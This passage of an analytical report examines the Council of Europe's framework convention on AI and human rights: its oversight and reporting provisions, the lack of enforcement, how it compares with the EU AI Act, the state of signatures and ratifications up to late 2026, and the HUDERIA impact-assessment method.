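Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority, or a unit within a government department if it is functionally independent. Stoyanova traces how the drafters weakened this article by replacing the "national supervisory authorities" of the zero draft with unspecified "mechanisms". By comparison, the authorities under Convention 108+ can issue decisions on violations and impose administrative sanctions. Stoyanova notes that the Explanatory Report calls for distance from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, which may influence the technical standards.

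The Conference of the Parties will bring together representatives of the states that have ratified. Its tasks include discussing problems, recommending how to interpret the treaty and considering amendments. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force, but the treaty sets no schedule for its meetings. Under Article 24, each Party must report to it within two years of becoming bound, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public authorities and private companies. A state that chose "other appropriate measures" will therefore have to explain what they are.

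No court enforces the treaty, and no one can fine a state for breaking it. If two Parties disagree about its meaning, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. The Conference can help only in a consultative role, and its recommendations are not binding, although according to the Explanatory Report the Parties should take them into account in good faith.

That leaves peer pressure, in which the Assembly placed much of its hope. There is some precedent. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director quoted by Ævarsdóttir, thought the text fell short of expectations, but credited similar committees with turning the conventions on cybercrime and data protection into global benchmarks. Those committees, however, had more specific rules to build on. Ævarsdóttir regarded the reporting duty as compensation for the compromise on companies. The duty is a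 useful safeguard, but it does not stop a government from keeping a weak voluntary code if it is willing to defend that code to other governments.

### Whether abstract duties are weak ones

The EU's AI Act regulates companies and public bodies directly, bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and provides for fines. The treaty binds only states and has no risk categories, but Stoyanova warns against assuming that it therefore protects people less. Under the Act, a tool that helps officials examine asylum claims can avoid the high-risk label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", whereas the treaty's general duties do not depend on such a classification. This is a fair point about one provision, but the comparison leaves out the Act's bans. Systems that profile people also cannot avoid the label in this way, and Articles 14 and 15 of the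 treaty have their own vague threshold. Article 27 of the treaty also reduces its practical effect between EU countries, which are to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, provided this does not undermine the treaty's purpose.

The Explanatory Report says that no provision of the treaty is meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations, and the lack of new rights is a common criticism. The treaty still does more than repeat that human rights apply to AI. It includes duties to manage risks, oversee compliance and report to other states, and the Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations" in Article 14.

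The criticism of the vague wording is stronger. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions objected to the repeated use of "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and to the many references to domestic law in a treaty meant to set common standards. Stoyanova agrees in part. CAHAI had wanted a treaty to specify what broad rights mean for AI. It could have said, for example, that defendants may contest evidence that an AI system helped to produce. In Stoyanova's view, Article 4, which requires states to keep AI consistent with their human rights obligations, does not provide that detail.

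Stoyanova argues, however, that abstract duties need not be weaker, because courts can specify what they require. The European Court of Human Rights often uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. If a person complained to the Court that an automated decision had violated their right to private life, the judges could use the AI treaty's principles to work out what the state should have done to protect that person. They might even conclude from the principle of individual autonomy that, in some situations, people must be able to refuse a decision made by AI. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system. Its closest judgments were about mass surveillance and facial recognition.

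This is a plausible way for the treaty to matter, but it is somewhat circular. The drafters kept the principles general because they expected human rights law to supply the detail, while Stoyanova thinks human rights law is not yet detailed enough and could take guidance from the principles. Judges would have to work out most of the detail case by case, and could do so only for states that accept the Court's jurisdiction, which Canada, Japan and the United States do not. If those countries ratified, their own governments, legislatures and courts would mainly determine what the general duties mean there.

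## Signature and ratification, September 2024 to December 2026

The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The European Union and nine states signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Cocking's *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly.

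On 23 October 2026, more than two years after the Council of Europe treaty opened for signature, the Dutch government's register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force.

### Who has signed

The register gives these dates for the signatures after Vilnius:

| Date | Signatory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
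| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | 21 |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists Montenegro among the states that signed in Vilnius. That looks like a mistake, since the register and Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* both list the same ten first signatories, without Montenegro.

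Fifteen of the Council of Europe's 46 member states have signed the convention themselves, and the EU has signed for another 27. The remaining four, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, have not signed. Support is weaker among the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiation. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, but Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

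At present, a country that did not help draft the treaty cannot sign it. Under Article 31, such a country can join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every Party. Canada and Japan signed in Paris during France's AI Action Summit, just before a Council of Europe event about African involvement in AI governance, according to *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty* by Alain Berset, who succeeded Pejčinović Burić as Secretary General. An African government that wanted to join after the event would have had to wait for the treaty to enter into force.

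### Why EU countries have not signed separately

The EU and its member countries often join a treaty together when they share powers over its subject. The Commission argued that only the EU, not its member countries, could join this one.

The argument rests on the EU's founding treaties, under which the EU alone may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. This can apply when EU law already covers most of the agreement's subject. According to the Commission, the AI Act already covers most of the convention's subject. The Act fully harmonises the rules for selling and using AI systems in the EU. The Act and the convention both take their definition of AI from the OECD, can reach public bodies and companies, and leave out national security, military uses and most research. If France or Poland took on its own obligations under the convention,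 it might apply them in ways that conflict with the Act.

The overlap is not complete, but the legal test does not require it to be. For the treaty's duties on protecting democratic debate, for example, the Commission had to point to other EU laws, such as those on online platforms and political advertising. National security is more awkward because it remains the responsibility of each member country. The Commission therefore promised to take no position on AI used for national security when it represents the EU in the Conference of the Parties.

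The Commission wants the EU, joining as a single Party, to have 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member country. If all 21 signatories ratified and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority. The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus, so any other Party could block this. If one did, the Commission would propose letting the member countries join alongside the EU.

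This fallback cannot help bring the treaty into force, because the Conference will set the rules for it only afterwards. For now, the EU's approach means that more than half of the Council of Europe's members cannot supply the missing ratifications.

### How the EU ratified

On 3 June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty. The member governments had a draft decision within seven weeks, judging by the date on the Danish version, the Council of the EU's *Rådets afgørelse om indgåelse på Den Europæiske Unions vegne af Europarådets rammekonvention* (2025). They then needed the consent of the European Parliament, which gave it on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

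The governments adopted the final decision, which appears in Polish as the Council of the EU's *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2026/1080* (2026), on 21 April. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, during the annual session of the Committee of Ministers, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. This was 20 months after signature, although the Commission considered the text fully consistent with an existing EU law.

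### Three declarations on private companies

Three signatories have filed the declaration that Article 3 requires about private companies. The other 18, including the United Kingdom and the United States, have until they ratify to decide whether to apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

Norway made its declaration in Vilnius. In a single sentence, it undertook to apply the main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to the activities of private actors. It attached no conditions and did not say how it would apply them.

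Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and does not describe the measures. Ukraine also declared that the treaty will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains full control there.

The EU made the same choice as Norway but also specified how it would carry it out. It will apply Chapters II to VI to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU "through the implementation of" the AI Act, with other EU laws contributing where relevant. In effect, the EU has declared that its existing legislation already meets the treaty's requirements, so companies in the EU should notice little difference.

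Norway, which is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the European Economic Area (EEA), also considered whether the AI Act is sufficient to carry out the treaty. In June 2025 the Norwegian government put two proposals out for consultation together, a law that would bring the AI Act into Norwegian law and ratification of the treaty. The responsible ministry thought the new law would be enough.

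Six current and former law researchers at the University of Oslo disagreed in the university's *Høringssvar* (2025). They argued that the AI Act mostly regulates those who make and use AI systems and gives few rights to the people affected by them. Its right to an explanation of a decision covers only certain listed high-risk uses. The list generally excludes AI in medical devices, so a patient whose treatment depends on such a system may have no right under the Act to learn that it was involved or to have its role explained. Article 14 of the treaty instead applies to any system that could significantly affect human rights.

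The researchers have identified a gap between the two texts, but this does not necessarily mean that Norway would breach the treaty. Article 14 requires states to inform the people affected only "where appropriate and applicable", and the ministry can reply that Norwegian administrative law already implies many of these rights. The researchers answered that rights are unclear and hard to predict when people have to infer them from general rules. The same question arises for the EU. Its data protection law fills part of the gap, but its main safeguard on automated decisions covers those made solely by automated means, while the treaty also covers decisions "substantially informed" by an AI system.

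Because the EU relies on the AI Act, the strength of its promise on companies now depends on a law that it can amend. Ten weeks after the EU ratified the treaty, amendments took effect that postponed some of the Act's safety requirements (Teige, 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*). The postponement broke no treaty obligation, because the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

### When the treaty can enter into force

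The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. That period begins once five signatories have ratified, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state.

Suppose that Norway ratifies in February 2027, Japan in March, Ukraine in April and Canada in May. With the EU, that makes five ratifications, but only Norway and Ukraine are Council of Europe members, so the three-month waiting period does not begin. Moldova then ratifies on 15 June and becomes the third member. The waiting period ends on 15 September, and the treaty enters into force for all six on 1 October 2027. Their first reports on what they have done would be due by 1 October 2029. A state that ratified later would have its own waiting period, calculated in the same way.

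Some web pages wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. In August 2025, Werner added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) stating that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect that November. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it. Headlines also blur the difference between signing and ratifying. The Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) reports only a signature and explains that Ukraine's parliament still has to ratify the treaty.

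The Dutch register can be a few weeks behind. According to its change log for the Council of Europe treaty, it added the EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 on 3 June and took a month to add Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature. Even so, the treaty cannot have been in force at the start of December 2026, because that required a fifth ratification by 31 August, and more than seven weeks after that date the register still showed only one.

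### Who might ratify next

Norway looked like an early candidate for ratification. It signed on the first day, chose the stricter option for companies and consulted on ratification within a year. The national human rights institution, Norges institusjon for menneskerettigheter, supported ratification in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). It added that the treaty could limit police use of AI even where the AI Act's rules on policing fall outside Norway's EEA obligations.

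But the ministry was relying on the new AI law to meet the treaty's requirements, and that law was still not in place in August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). On 30 October the government opened another consultation, on the EU's amendments to the Act. Norway could ratify before the law is ready, but it would be promising to apply the treaty to companies without the legislation it had planned to use. Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have also signed the treaty, adopt EU law through the EEA as Norway does and may face the same delay.

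Switzerland has the most definite plan. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify and ordered a draft of the necessary legal changes for public consultation by the end of 2026. It prefers to amend the laws of particular sectors, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Parliament must then approve the package, and voters can demand a referendum on it, so ratification in 2027 seems unlikely.

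When it signed the treaty, the British government said it would work with regulators, the devolved governments and local authorities to carry it out. It normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before it can ratify, and it has shown little sign of urgency. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). It covers cooperation on computing, defence, the testing of advanced models and international AI governance, but does not mention the treaty, which both countries signed on the same day in 2024. The omission is weak evidence, since a statement about new projects need not list old commitments, but the statement would have been an obvious place to announce a plan to ratify.

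Canada and Japan signed without declaring how they would apply the convention to companies, and neither had ratified by late October 2026. Canada's proposed law on AI in the private sector lapsed in January 2025, a month before Canada signed, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that relies mainly on voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties. Both countries could ratify on the basis of "other appropriate measures" for companies instead of applying the convention to them in full, and Japan's law fits the first option better.

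### The United States after 2024

The Biden administration signed the treaty two months before the 2024 presidential election. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has shown no interest in ratifying it.

On its first day, the new administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the main domestic policy behind the American position in the talks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, on the day Canada and Japan signed the treaty, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI. The United States declined to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including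 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

None of these steps dealt with the AI treaty. In October 2026 the register still listed the United States as a signatory, with no declaration on companies. The administration could notify the Council of Europe that it does not intend to ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, but it has little reason to do so because an unratified signature puts almost no burden on it. A later president could take the treaty up again. Ratifying it by the usual route would require the support of two thirds of the senators voting.

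The treaty can enter into force without the United States, since it does not require ratification by any particular country. But the United States, whose participation did most to shape the rule on companies, is among the states least likely to ratify.

### HUDERIA and the end of the CAI

In November 2024, while governments considered ratification, the CAI adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had helped to develop it. States can use all of it, adapt parts of it or design their own method.

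HUDERIA has four parts. Take a city that wants to use AI to rank applicants for social housing:

- In the context-based risk analysis, officials describe what the system would do, what data it would use and whom it could affect. They then decide whether the risks call for a fuller assessment.
- For stakeholder engagement, they ask applicants, tenants' groups and others affected what could go wrong.
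- In the risk and impact assessment, they judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is. A family that the system wrongly ranks low might spend another year in temporary housing, and no later correction would give that year back.
- The mitigation plan sets out what the city will do about these harms. It might have a caseworker check every low ranking and give applicants a way to appeal.

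The city would repeat the assessment as the system or its use changed. This follows the same logic as the treaty's Article 16 on risk management, but using HUDERIA does not in itself prove that a state complies. A city or company can use HUDERIA without waiting for ratifications, even in a country that never joins the treaty.

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and the Conference of the Parties cannot take over the follow-up until the treaty is in force. Until then, the Council of Europe's work on AI depends on which committees the Committee of Ministers sets up.
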